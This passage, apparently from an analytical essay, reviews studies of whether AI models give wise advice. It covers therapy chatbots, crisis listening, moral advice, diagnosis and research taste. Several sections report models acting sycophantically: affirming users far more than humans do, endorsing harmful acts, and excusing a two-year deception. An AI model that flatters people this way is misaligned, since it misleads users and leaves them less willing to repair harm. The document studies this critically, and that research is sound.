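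The scores on individual skills are more useful than the total. Dolan reports that the chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as conveying empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively. It did worse on techniques specific to CBT, and was unreliable at identifying the beliefs behind a student's problem, guiding the student to insights, and adapting its methods to the individual. Herbener told Dolan that the chatbot showed promise in keeping to the treatment protocol but might have trouble adapting it to different people.

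This fits Johnson and colleagues' account of wisdom quite closely. The chatbot had the object-level strategies, since it knew the techniques and could carry out the steps. It was weaker at deciding which technique a particular student needed, which takes practical judgment. The evidence comes from one chatbot with one set of instructions, so a stronger model might close the gap.

### Talking and listening

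*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) studied how models behave with people in acute distress. Crisis workers listen and calm the person before they inform or solve problems, because stress reduces how much information people can take in. In the study, GPT-4.1 played seven family members who had just learned of a relative's dementia diagnosis. These seven had five psychological profiles, because one pair differed only in gender and another only in age. Each of four models released in 2025 advised all seven, and GPT-5.4 scored the 28 conversations.

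| Model | Average words per turn | Model's words for each word from the help-seeker | Premature problem-solving, times per conversation | Crisis-intervention skill (0–36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 313 | 1.84 | 1.0 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 354 | 1.88 | 0.7 | 31.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 587 | 3.26 | 4.3 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 276 | 1.79 | 0.7 | 28.3 |

All four models wrote far more than their help-seekers, and all sometimes offered solutions before they had explored the situation. They almost never hurried past an expression of emotion, though the team had expected them to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote longer turns than GPT-4.1 but scored much higher for crisis skill, so the quality of support depends on more than length.

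The study has no human responders, so it cannot show that people would talk less than the models. The ratios imply that the simulated help-seekers wrote about 150 to 190 words per turn. Someone who has just heard such news would probably type less, which would make the imbalance worse unless the models shortened their replies to match. Fonseca and colleagues caution that a model's interpretation of a simulated person's feelings does not measure anyone's feelings. Only one model scored these conversations, and it came from the same company as one of the four advisors. The word counts are the most reliable part of the result because they do not depend on that model's scores.

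Long, thorough replies helped ChatGPT do better than the physicians, but they are a fault in a conversation with a frightened person. The fault may be easy to fix, since the 65 students' chatbot exchanged more than one message a minute with them, and Fonseca and colleagues think developers could feasibly improve brevity and listening. If an instruction can remove the fault, it is weak evidence of poor judgment. But a good counsellor does not need the instruction, and people who turn to a general chatbot in a crisis are unlikely to give it.

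### From one good reply to sustained help

Models' warmth seems to carry over from single replies to whole sessions. Models won the comparisons of single replies largely on empathy, and the students' chatbot also did better than human therapists on empathy. Skill in fitting a treatment to a person carries over less well. Ratings of single replies could not have shown this, because an advisor who writes one reply to a fixed text gets no further messages to adapt to.

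Herbener told Dolan that good observable skill is not the same as clinical effectiveness, and that assessing chatbots may require new methods that account for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Therapists often consider it important to challenge a client's beliefs, but a chatbot that affirms everything could score well for empathy and collaboration while leaving the client no better off.

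A course of therapy also lasts for weeks, during which the therapist plans ahead, reviews what the client tried between sessions, and learns which earlier advice was mistaken. None of these comparisons went beyond one conversation, so they did not test whether a model would notice its own mistakes over time, which is close to what Cotton-Barratt means by avoiding large-scale errors. The largest study also included only students with mild or moderate distress. To protect them, the researchers excluded students with severe hopelessness or a risk of suicide, who would demand far more judgment from a therapist.

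## Whether raters can tell sound advice from well-worded advice

Ratings are evidence of good judgment only if raters give higher marks to sounder advice. Researchers can check this by keeping the writing quality roughly constant and changing something else, such as the verdict, the reasoning, or how far the reply sides with the person asking. In these experiments, readers caught some faults reliably, but they also gave higher marks to replies that wrongly took their side.

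### Reasons and persuasion

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. For each conflict, GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favour of the selfish option and four in favour of the generous one. The case for selling the laptop online was that the extra $100 could pay for education or new equipment and that the uncle would probably understand.

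In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read either selfish or generous advice on six such conflicts. Landes and colleagues told some that ChatGPT had written it and others that a man with a PhD in philosophy had. Readers rated the philosopher as more reliable, and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous. But the stated author had no detectable effect on their own answers. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than people who read generous advice, whichever author they were told.

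The quality ratings in this experiment are some of the best evidence that raters respond to more than polish. The same model wrote both sets of advice at the same length, yet readers gave the generous advice 78.9 out of 100 and the selfish advice 39.2. The standard deviations were 18.2 and 30.1, so if the scores were roughly normal, the chance that a random reader of the generous advice gave the higher score is

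P = Φ((78.9 − 39.2) / √(18.2² + 30.1²)) = Φ(1.13) ≈ 0.87

Readers disliked these verdicts even when they were well written. But the verdicts were easy to dislike, since most people already think it is shabby to break a promise to an uncle for $100.

The second experiment tested whether an advisor's record affects how much its advice sways people. Its 490 participants first put their own questions to "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either useful or useless. The useless version told one person with idle teammates to try daily interpretive dance and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38. They then saw advice on a conflict they had already answered, presented as AdviceAI's but taken from the first experiment. It shifted their answers about as much whichever version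 they had used, although those who had used the useless version still rated AdviceAI lower afterwards.

In the third experiment, 663 people all received the selfish recommendation in one of three versions. One gave the original reasons, one gave no reasons and added a neutral restatement of the situation to match the length, and one gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. The original reasons moved people no further towards the selfish option than the bare recommendation did. The absurd reasons moved them about seven points away from it.

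Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing about it looks wrong, a rule of thumb they call "seems good enough". *Justification optional* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,269 people and one dilemma about sacrificing a life. People accepted advice no more readily when it came with a justification, and this was equally true when the researchers credited the advice to a human moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice of any kind offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, people have this weakness with any advisor, not only with chatbots.

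A less worrying explanation is that the reasons, such as $300 being more than $200, were too obvious to add anything. A reason the reader had missed, such as GPT-4's point that the doctor in the trust fund letter might have chosen shorter hours, could well have more effect. However, people who read the original reasons reported rethinking their answers more than people who read only the recommendation, even though their answers shifted no further.

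Ratings matter more than persuasion for the blind comparisons, and in these experiments they varied more with the quality of the reasons than persuasion did. Participants rated AdviceAI's quality highest after the original reasons, lower after the bare recommendation and lowest after the absurd reasons. But the test was coarse, because none of the experiments compared a strong argument with a weak one that sounded equally good, as a reader must when choosing between a columnist and a model.

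### Agreement with the person asking

A well-worded reply can also be unsound because it takes the asker's side when it shouldn't. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) gives an example from a study of sycophancy. Someone found no bins in a park, hung their bags of rubbish on a tree at the entrance, and asked a Reddit forum whether this was wrong. The most popular reply was that parks deliberately don't provide bins, because bins attract vermin and visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

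The study is Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science. They gave 11 models three collections of prompts: 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the forum r/AmITheAsshole whose authors the community had voted to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Another model then labelled each reply, and Cheng and colleagues calculated an action endorsement rate:

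endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the action / (replies that explicitly affirm it + replies that explicitly do not)

On the open-ended requests, human advisors affirmed users 39 percent of the time, and the models' average was 48 percent higher. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of the forum cases and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts. The headline figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This probably means percentage points, although it is worded like a ratio, since 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the models affirmed users in about 87 percent of the open-ended requests.

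The endorsement rate excludes neutral replies. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to open-ended requests (about 29 percent) explicitly took a side, so an endorsement rate of 87 percent means that roughly a quarter of all replies endorsed what the person had done or planned. Cheng and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that the results also held when they counted implicit affirmation.

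Three further experiments tested how being agreed with affects people. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or matched the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives over eight turns with a model set up either to endorse users' actions or not to.

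| Effect of the agreeable replies, in points on a 7-point scale | Imagined dispute, varying the tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

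Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who received disagreeing replies, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who received agreeable ones. Making the tone warm or machine-like did not change these effects, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. The experiments had no neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore cannot show how much of the gap came from agreeable replies making people less willing to apologise or admit fault, and how much from disagreeing replies making them more willing.

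The bottom row of the table is the most important for blind ratings. In the imagined disputes, the forum had voted that the person was in the wrong, and readers gave higher marks to the reply that contradicted the vote. The size of the preference can be put on the same scale as the comparisons with columnists. In the live chats the 95 percent interval for the quality difference ran from 0.27 to 0.66, which implies a standard error of about 0.10. With about 400 people in each group, the standard deviation of individual ratings is then about 0.10 / √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 1.4, so

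d ≈ 0.46 / 1.4 ≈ 0.33

and the agreeable model would get the higher rating in about 59 percent of random pairings. This is almost exactly GPT-4's original margin over Appiah. It doesn't follow that GPT-4 won by flattery, but a margin of that size can come from agreement alone.

The raters in the blind comparisons were outsiders with nothing to defend, but Terwiesch and Meincke asked theirs to imagine facing the dilemma themselves. In Cheng's experiments, people who only imagined the dispute favoured the agreeable reply by more than people discussing their own quarrel did. The forum's voters, who judged as outsiders, found the same people at fault. Asking raters to put themselves in the letter writer's place may therefore make them worse judges of the advice.

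The preference is hard to correct because people don't notice it. Cheng's participants rated the agreeable and disagreeing models as equally objective, HealthDay reports. One man asked a model about having pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. It replied that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". The reply sounds like a counsellor's assessment, but it excuses a two-year lie. GPT-4 did tell the husband with the trust fund to confess, but he had written that the secret was hard to bear, so this may also have been the advice he hoped for.

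A more accurate model can get lower ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and challenged its answers to factual questions. When challenged, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the version with no special instructions and 8.7 percent for the version told to agree with users. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and 198 others used one for feedback on their emails. Users rated the version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the version told to agree with users significantly lower than the one with no special instructions. However, discussing policy opinions and emails gave users little chance to catch factual mistakes.

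Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. They found the same of preference models, which developers train on human ratings and then use to train chatbots. Raters' mistakes can therefore end up in chatbots' advice, and later raters may reward them again.

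Two later papers suggest that raters are less easily swayed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the replies people preferred in three large collections of ratings were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The largest margins were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures several facets of sycophancy separately. Raters thought well of replies that showed excitement, but not as well of obsequious ones. People may reject grovelling but still reward subtler agreement, like that given to the man with the girlfriend.

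### Objections to the human baseline

Whether models flatter more than people do depends on which people they are compared with. Cheng and colleagues took their human answers to the open-ended requests from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that the human data came overwhelmingly from Reddit. They cite Movva and colleagues (2026) for the claim that the norm on Reddit is to be argumentative, and Luo and colleagues (2025) for evidence that people bend their advice towards the asker's opinion. A friend might have told the park visitor not to worry about it. In a letter to Science, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University (2026) also questioned whether highly rated comments and expert replies were suitable baselines.

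Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an advisor, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement. They had chosen strangers with no stake as their baseline because many users expect a neutral opinion from AI. Their findings also held when they used online crowdworkers' judgments instead of Reddit's. They left open whether close friends would agree with the person asking more or less than strangers do.

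The forum result has a different weakness. Cheng and colleagues selected only posts whose authors the voters had found in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the author was zero by construction. A model choosing at random would have sided with about half the authors, close to the models' average of 51 percent. That is poor performance if the voters were right, but it doesn't show a lean towards the user unless the models also side with authors too often when the voters are split or against the other party. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) contains a related objection, that gaps between models and human baselines may reflect general disagreement between models and people about morality.

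Other evidence makes it unlikely that sycophancy is only an artefact of Reddit. Maier and colleagues compared live human and model advisors working from similar instructions, and 87 percent of the models affirmed what the person was doing, against 47 percent of the humans. That human rate is not far above the 39 percent in Cheng's data, although the two studies used different questions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses no human baseline and instead counts the considerations a model raises for and against a person's initial leaning. Over 30 decisions, 62 percent of the considerations favoured the leaning, and more than half did so in 28 of the 30. Some of that tilt would be legitimate if people already tend to lean towards the better option.

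The critics have weakened the estimate of how much more models agree than people do, but their criticism does not affect the finding that readers rate agreeable replies higher. That finding came from random assignment and did not require a comparison with human advisors.

### What people want now and what helps later

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, argue that telling models to agree less would not fix the problem, since a challenge can be constructive or merely contemptuous. They score each reply on whether it soothes or challenges, and on whether it helps the person face reality and make their own choice. Of the five resulting approaches, the Healer comforts and the Stoic challenges, both constructively. The Enabler comforts without helping the person face the situation, the Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward, and the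 Technician gives neutral, practical help.

They applied this to replies to 1,280 Reddit posts in 14 contexts. Another model classified 46.2 percent of the community's chosen replies as Healer, compared with 91.3 to 99.8 percent of the replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To summarise the variety, they used the exponential of the entropy, where pᵢ is the share of replies taking approach i:

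N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

N ranges from 1, if every reply takes the same approach, to 5, if all five approaches are equally common. The human replies scored 3.87, and the models' replies scored between 1.01 and 1.45. Most of the models' replies were therefore constructive comfort, not flattery, but the models gave it to nearly everyone. Using other models as classifiers changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

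Kumar, Vold and colleagues then trained a small open model to imitate the human replies and asked 178 people with experience of giving advice to rank the results without knowing the source. Each rater ranked the replies once by what the person asking would want now and once by what would help them make progress, even if it was less comforting. The original reassuring model beat the imitators about three times in four on both rankings. Raters thought the imitators less truthful, more harmful and worse in tone. They had good reason to reject the imitators, because many of the replies that should have been constructive challenges were cynical instead.

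In a second study, 159 raters judged another version of the model, which the team had trained first to choose an approach that suited the situation, in its own words, and then to improve the quality of its replies. Raters liked this version about as much as the original and expected it to help more in the longer term, though they also saw more potential harm in it. Asking about the longer term can therefore reveal a merit that asking only about immediate preference would miss, but the answers are still only raters' forecasts.

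The lack of variety matters because a good advisor has to recognise which people need comfort and which need to be challenged. The original small model offered a constructive challenge in only 7.9 percent of the cases that called for one, even with six attempts, compared with 97.2 percent when the situation called for support. Rating single replies to different letters is a poor way to catch this, because each comforting reply can seem reasonable on its own and the fault appears only when someone reads many of them together.

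### Lay and expert raters

The evidence so far is mixed on whether experts notice things that ordinary readers miss. In Meincke's study, academics and clergy chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's slightly less often than online raters did. Health professionals strongly preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of physicians on Reddit, but mental health professionals preferred a psychiatrist's full session to ChatGPT's.

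Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, collected questions from people whose partners or former partners used phones, shared accounts or trackers to monitor or harass them, a situation where bad advice can be dangerous. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots built for survivors of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee, answered the questions. Two researchers marked each reply for accuracy, completeness, safety and whether a survivor could act on it. They judged 81 percent of the replies ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60 percent left out critical safety warnings.

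In eight replies about spyware on a phone, for example, GPT-4o recommended a VPN, which encrypts traffic as it leaves the device. Spyware reads messages on the phone itself, so a VPN does not stop it. The suggestion sounds competent, and neither a frightened reader without technical knowledge nor a rater recruited online would have reason to doubt it.

Prakash and colleagues also surveyed 114 survivors about how easily they could act on the replies. Some found the replies "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow, and mentioned cost and technical difficulty. They also pointed out that the abuser might escalate, a danger outsiders can easily miss. The survivors were lay raters, but they knew from experience what can go wrong. Nearly all the blind comparisons lacked raters with that kind of knowledge.

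The 81 percent figure is not comparable with the preferences in earlier studies, because a reply could fail just by being incomplete and there were no human replies for comparison. Many Reddit physicians would also have failed on the same criterion. But the marking method may explain part of the difference in the models' results. Prakash's researchers checked each reply against a list of things it had to get right, whereas the health professionals who preferred ChatGPT gave only overall marks for quality and empathy. Experts asked which reply is better may judge much as lay readers do, without looking for a missing safety warning as they would if they had to check for one.

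### How much weight the ratings can bear

The illustrative calculation with Bayes' rule assumed that a fluent imitator would win the ratings 80 percent of the time. The experiments suggest that this rate varies with what is wrong with the advice.

Ratings are a good test of whether advice offends ordinary morality. If a generous reply outscores a selfish one 87 percent of the time, a win raises the chance that a reply is the generous one from 50 percent to 87. Raters also catch absurd reasoning and needless cruelty. Ratings are slightly misleading about candour. When an agreeable reply outscores a disagreeing one in 59 percent of pairings, a win lowers the chance that a reply is the candid one from 50 percent to 41. There is no comparable figure for missing facts and warnings, but readers who lack the knowledge cannot mark a reply down for leaving it out.

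A model trained to imitate a great deal of decent advice would rarely violate ordinary morality or give absurd reasons. Its likely faults are agreeing too readily, leaving out something important, and comforting a person who needed to be challenged. Raters catch these faults least well, so an assumption of 0.8 or so seems about right for everyday letters, and perhaps a little low where the model has learned to please.

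The blind comparisons are fairly strong evidence that models write clear, considerate advice whose verdicts most readers find acceptable. They are weak evidence that the advice was candid or complete, and weaker still that it suited the person asking better than the alternatives. Howe's control for length removed one superficial advantage, but no similar control exists for agreement. Future comparisons could reduce the problem with little extra effort by including letters whose writers are plainly in the wrong, asking raters to judge as outsiders, and having specialists mark what each reply left out.

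## Perspective-taking and judgment tests that can be marked

Raters often miss what a well-written reply leaves out. A test with an answer key avoids this problem because warmth and polish earn no marks if the answer is wrong. Psychologists have long had such tests for working out what other people think and feel and for choosing a sensible response to a social situation, both skills a good advisor needs. Medical cases with a known diagnosis can be marked in the same way. Problems with little precedent are harder to mark, and models have done much worse on the main test of that kind.

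### Stories about what other people believe

Perspective-taking means working out what another person believes, feels or intends. The standard test for children is a false-belief story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer "in the basket", the child has to separate what Sally believes from what is true. A faux pas story is harder. Lisa visits her friend Jill, who has just put up new curtains, and says that the curtains are horrible and she hopes Jill will replace them. The test-taker has to see that the remark hurt Jill and that Lisa did not know the curtains were new.

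Advice on the trust fund letter needs the same skill, because the advisor has to imagine how the truth would look to a spouse who has believed for years that the money came from consulting.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gave stories of this kind to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but badly on faux pas. Asked whether someone like Lisa knew about the curtains, it tended to reply that the story did not contain that information. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly. It had made the inference but would not commit to it, much as it stayed abstract on the Ethicist letters where Appiah gave a clear instruction.

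Llama 2 scored higher than people on the faux pas test by answering that the speaker did not know the fact that made the remark hurtful. It gave the same answer when researchers rewrote the stories so that the speaker did know. Because that answer is always correct on the original stories, a model that always gave it would score as well as one that understood them.

### Games against an opponent who adapts

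Other researchers have also found that models solve standard stories but fail on slightly altered ones. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two games instead of stories, and a player who misreads the opponent loses points.

In the first game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Each model or person played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to the employee's habits. Without special instructions, GPT-4.1 worked in 5 percent of rounds and DeepSeek's model in 1 percent, so the program could easily exploit them. GPT-4.1's average payoff was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for the 67 human players. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing, its payoff rose to 0.56. GPT-5, a reasoning model,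 scored 0.53 without that prompt, close to the human average.

The second game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The simplest did not try to predict the player's moves, the next did, and the most sophisticated also allowed for the player predicting its moves. To beat each program, a player had to reason one step further than it did. People did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. GPT-5's overall lead over people was d = 1.58, so a random GPT-5 run would outscore a random person about 87 percent of the time. DeepSeek's model did worse than people.

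The human players had three seconds for each move and had to remember the earlier rounds, while the models had no time limit and a prompt that listed every past move. Much of GPT-5's lead could therefore come from time and memory. Still, GPT-5 could not have recalled the opponent's behaviour from its training, so the result is better evidence of reasoning about another mind than a test based on a familiar story. The game also differs from a one-time decision, such as confessing to a spouse, because it has many rounds and scores each one.

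### Social tests with an expert key

A situational judgment test describes a social or work situation and scores the chosen response against an answer key based on expert judgment. An item might describe a colleague who presents your work as their own in a meeting and offer four responses, from correcting them on the spot to saying nothing.

To make the answer key, test developers usually collect situations and possible responses, often from people who do the job. They ask a panel of experts to rate how effective each response would be, then keep only the items on which the experts agree. Test-takers earn points for choosing the responses the panel rated highly, and sometimes for identifying the ones it rated worst.

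*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) compared five chatbots with 276 people on an established test of this type. Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and you.com's assistant scored significantly higher than the people did. The chatbots' ratings of the responses also closely followed the experts' ratings.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests of understanding and managing emotions. The models averaged 81 percent, against 56 percent for people in the test developers' original samples. GPT-4 then wrote new items for all five tests, and people found them about as difficult as the originals. This makes it unlikely that the models were only recalling published answers.

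These margins are large, but the third step in making a key, dropping every item on which the experts disagree, limits what they mean. It keeps the situations that have an accepted answer and removes those where two good rules conflict, which on Johnson and colleagues' account are the ones that call for wisdom. Someone with better judgment than the panel also loses marks for disagreeing with it. A model trained on a great deal of advice about handling colleagues is well placed to know what a panel would approve of. Some emotional intelligence tests base their key on a theory of which emotions follow from which events, but textbook theories are also in the training text.

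A model that had only the tone of good advice would not pick the right option from a list in which every option is equally well written. The test results therefore count against the crudest version of the imitation argument, but they provide little evidence about how models handle unfamiliar problems.

### Cases with a true answer

A diagnosis can be right or wrong regardless of what a panel thinks, but the ratings of replies to patients on Reddit did not test whether diagnoses were correct. Microsoft tested its system on cases whose diagnosis was already known. It published the results in Science on 22 October 2026, alongside an announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

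The system, MAI-DxO, runs a language model as a panel of simulated doctors. They propose diagnoses, question the patient, order tests and argue with one another before settling on an answer. The system also weighs each test's cost against what it might reveal. According to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of the hardest cases, 304 published in the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians got 22 percent right without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

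The comparison is fairer to the physicians than Microsoft's first attempt. In 2025 the company reported scores of 85 percent for its system and 19.9 percent for 21 American and British doctors. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that the doctors were all generalists and could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Letting physicians look things up narrowed a 61-point gap by about 14 points.

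The physicians in the new study were still generalists. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) notes that hospitals normally pass such cases to specialists or teams from several fields, whom the study did not include. The 83 to 36 result therefore doesn't show how the system compares with the doctors who would actually see these patients. The journal also publishes its cases with their solutions, so a model might have been trained on some of them. Both objections are weaker for the emergency cases, which came from hospital records and which generalists do see. The system still led by 33 points on those cases.

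This is the strongest evidence from marked tests that models have more than fluency. It also covers part of what Johnson and colleagues mean by wisdom, because the system had to identify what information was missing and choose which question to ask next. However, every case ended in one correct diagnosis. The system did not have to decide whether a frail patient should go through a painful treatment, which can be hard because of the values involved even when the facts are clear. The test was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish how patients would fare.

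IT Home also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's panel design added to it. General progress in AI has carried over to diagnosis. Under the wisdom lag claim, such progress should carry over less well to judgment, so it matters whether it also carries over to questions whose answers no one can look up.

### Choosing between research ideas

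Research taste, the sense of which approaches are worth pursuing, is a kind of practical judgment with few precedents to guide it, because a proposal worth funding by definition differs somewhat from earlier work.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to fellows at Anthropic, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have prompted them. One question came from an imagined developer whose defences against malicious instructions did well in tests but failed against new attacks after release. The model then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 questions.

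Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They had about six minutes per proposal. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both, and used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

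Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the worst about 41 percent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, were near chance.

A single system with strong technical skill and near-chance judgment is close to what a wisdom lag would look like. The studies of advice could not show this pattern within one system.

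### How much 92 pairs can show

A model that guessed on every pair would average 50 percent, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

so about 95 percent of guessing models would score between 40 and 60. Fable 5 is at the upper edge of that range. It was also the best of 19, and if 19 models guessed independently, the luckiest would be expected to score about 60. Real models make similar mistakes, which makes a lucky winner somewhat less likely, and Fable 5 did improve from 48 to 60 percent when it had more computation to reason with. But nobody should be confident that it has any skill at this task. By the same arithmetic, a score a few points below 50 is no evidence that a model's taste is worse than a coin's.

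The evidence that models do worse than people is stronger. The 17-point gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, treating the two figures as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs overlap, with some proposals appearing in many of them. A test this small could also easily miss slow improvement, since a rise from 50 to 58 percent between one generation of models and the next would look like noise.

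Some of the shortfall arises because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Baig and colleagues found that they did this although the instructions told them, like the human raters, not to focus on it. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so its overall score of 60 implies that it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A better prompt might remove this tendency, but it still matters because people want a wise advisor to set aside the question as posed when something else is more important.

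The proposals may also have put the models at a disadvantage. Baig and colleagues had used Opus 4.6 to pick the best of many drafts in several rounds before any person saw them. That would have removed many of the quality differences that a model can detect, while leaving those that only people notice. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the models or the people had the resources to form a considered opinion, though the people could at least talk to one another.

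### Whether the experts' labels are the truth

Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion and filtering for strong confidence raised this to 68 percent, and requiring a wide gap in scores raised it further. As with a situational judgment test, the agreement comes partly from discarding items on which experts disagree.

A simple model shows how much the remaining errors could matter. Suppose each researcher picks the truly better proposal with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

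q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77, which gives q ≈ 0.87

A model that picks the better proposal with probability p agrees with a researcher's label with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Setting this to 0.60 gives p ≈ 0.64. Random label errors would therefore lower Fable 5's measured skill by only a few points, and the researchers' by more.

Shared errors are the more serious problem, and no calculation can remove them. The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and probably share views about which approaches are promising. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to classify the reasons for disagreement. In 17 percent of cases someone had misread the proposal, which is easily fixed. Different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise accounted for 23 percent, and doing the research could settle these. Different weights on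 importance, novelty and tractability accounted for 21 percent, and these disagreements might not be settled at all.

Other studies confirm that experts are a shaky standard here. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 machine-written proposals, and their scores correlated at only r = 0.56. The three best AI judges correlated with the experts' average at between 0.51 and 0.59, which the paper treats as comparable. The fair benchmark is a little higher, because an average of two people is less noisy than one person. If a third expert were just like the first two, that expert's correlation with their average would be

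0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2) ≈ 0.63

With 50 proposals, the difference between 0.59 and 0.63 is negligible, so AI judges nearly matched experts here, though they did no better than chance on TASTE. The most likely reason they did better here is that these proposals came from nine systems and varied more in quality, which made them easier to tell apart.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. Their main measure was how closely these matched what researchers published in 2026, which avoided the need for expert labels. The models found the right broad directions but fell well short on concrete ideas. Reviewers also expected the proposals that matched nothing to be the least likely to succeed, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models lack taste and do not merely have different preferences.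 But a brilliant idea that nobody published in 2026 would also match nothing, and reviewers can miss such ideas. They can also misjudge ordinary work. One reviewer rated a real 2026 paper at 25 overall and 0 for soundness, and guessed that an AI had written it.

### Precedent and feedback

| Task | Precedent in training text | What settles the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories (Strachan and colleagues) | Plenty | The story itself | GPT-4 level with people or better |
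| Social and emotional tests (Mittelstädt and colleagues; Schlegel and colleagues) | Plenty | Expert agreement or theory | Most models ahead of the average person |
| Simulated diagnosis (iNews24) | Plenty, though hard cases are rare diseases or odd presentations | A known diagnosis | AI 83%, generalists 36% |
| Games against an adaptive opponent (Sohail and colleagues) | Some | A score after every round | GPT-5 level in one game and ahead in the other |
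| Research proposals on paper (Baig and colleagues) | Little | Expert opinion | Best model 60%, researchers 77% |

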